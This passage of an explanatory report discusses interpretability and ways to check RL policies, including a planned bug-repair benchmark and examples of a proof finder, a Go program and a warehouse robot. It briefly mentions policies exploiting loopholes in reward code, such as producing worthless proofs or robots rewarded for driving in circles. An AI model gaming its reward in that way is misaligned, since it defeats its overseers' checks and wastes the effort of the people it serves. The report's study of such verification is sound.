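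Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, as smith and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

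Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, it removes a major obstacle, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still not enough to predict what a policy will do. Researchers found the parts of KataGo's network that react to loops only after an adversary had shown them that loops mattered. Reading the network could have replaced other checks only if it had revealed the weakness before anyone exploited it.

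### Do explanations help people repair policies?

A more modest test is whether an explanation helps someone fix a policy known to be faulty. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark for this, EvalXRL, in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*. They have not run it yet, and they plan to have a language model do the repairs instead of a person.

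The researchers will put a known fault into a policy's training code or environment, give the model one explanation method and ask it to repair the policy. One planned environment is a 6-by-6 grid with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that subtract 5. One fault will lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure three steps away is then worth $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$ points, less than a small one next to the agent, so the agent collects small treasures instead. Other planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a traffic controller trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour.

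The result is a repair score,

$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to values from 0 to 1. If the broken policy earns 20 points, a policy trained without the fault earns 100 and the repaired one earns 60, the score is 0.5. The researchers will subtract the score that the model achieves without any explanation method, so a method gets no credit for repairs the model could have made anyway. They also plan a run in which the model receives a description of the fault. Each combination of fault and method will run at least six times.

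Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause. Earlier studies make this plausible, though one from 2021 found a benefit. It tested a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they looked at altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's decisions. But in a 2023 benchmark for language models, no explanation method helped people predict the models' behaviour better than they could with no explanation. A 2026 study of hidden faults in models found that most methods that read internals did no better than questioning the model.

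On this evidence, explanations can help people diagnose faults, including faults in the policy's training environment, but they don't yet let people certify that a policy has no faults.

### A proof finder, a Go program and a warehouse robot

This section uses three examples of policies that nobody understands: a proof finder that writes Lean proofs, a Go program that plays in matches, and a warehouse robot that fetches parcels near people.

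Output checks are enough for the proof finder. Its users read the statement of the theorem, run the proof through a verified checker in a sandbox, and reject whatever fails. They don't need to inspect the training environment. If the reward code has a loophole, the model may produce worthless attempts that waste their time, but a sound checker will reject them. Users need to know how often the model succeeds only to budget for computing. The checker covers only the proofs, so if the model also suggests a definition or explains in English why the theorem matters, someone has to judge that separately.

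A computer can check that each of the Go program's moves is legal but not that it is good, because nobody can calculate the best result from most positions. The environment is easy to check because the rules are short, but checking it doesn't reveal the program's weaknesses. Whether tests of behaviour are enough depends on the opponents. A club that wants a strong practice partner could have the program play 300 games against a random sample of its members. If it wins them all, the club can be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 1% of such games. Those 300 wins are almost no evidence of how it would do in a match with a large prize against someone who can practise against it beforehand. None of the four checks would currently justify relying on the program in that match, so the organisers would have to accept the risk of a loss.

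The warehouse robot needs different checks for different requirements. To prevent collisions with people, the company can use a small program that examines each movement before the robot makes it, and brakes if anyone is too close. If people only walk, the simulator's braking figure gives the safe distance of three metres from the earlier example. But the fully loaded robot brakes half as hard as it does in the simulator, and takes two seconds and two metres to stop. A person walking at 2 metres per second may come four metres closer in that time, so the safe distance is six metres. An output check that uses the simulator's figure would approve dangerous movements, so the company has to measure the real braking distance even if it never inspects the rest of the simulator.

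The program also needs information about where people are. If it relies on a neural network to recognise them in camera images, it depends on another policy that nobody understands. A fence avoids this problem, as does a light beam that stops the robot when someone crosses it.

For deliveries, the company can rely on tests of behaviour, because failures cost money but don't injure anyone. To be 95% confident that a robot blocks the main aisle in fewer than one hour in 1,000, the company needs to observe about 3,000 hours of operation without a blockage. Ten robots running the same policy for 16 hours a day would complete those hours in 19 days. The company would have to repeat the test after retraining the policy or rearranging the shelves. Checking the simulator and the reward code first makes a successful test more likely, and it costs less than discovering in the third week that the code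 rewarded the robots for driving in circles.
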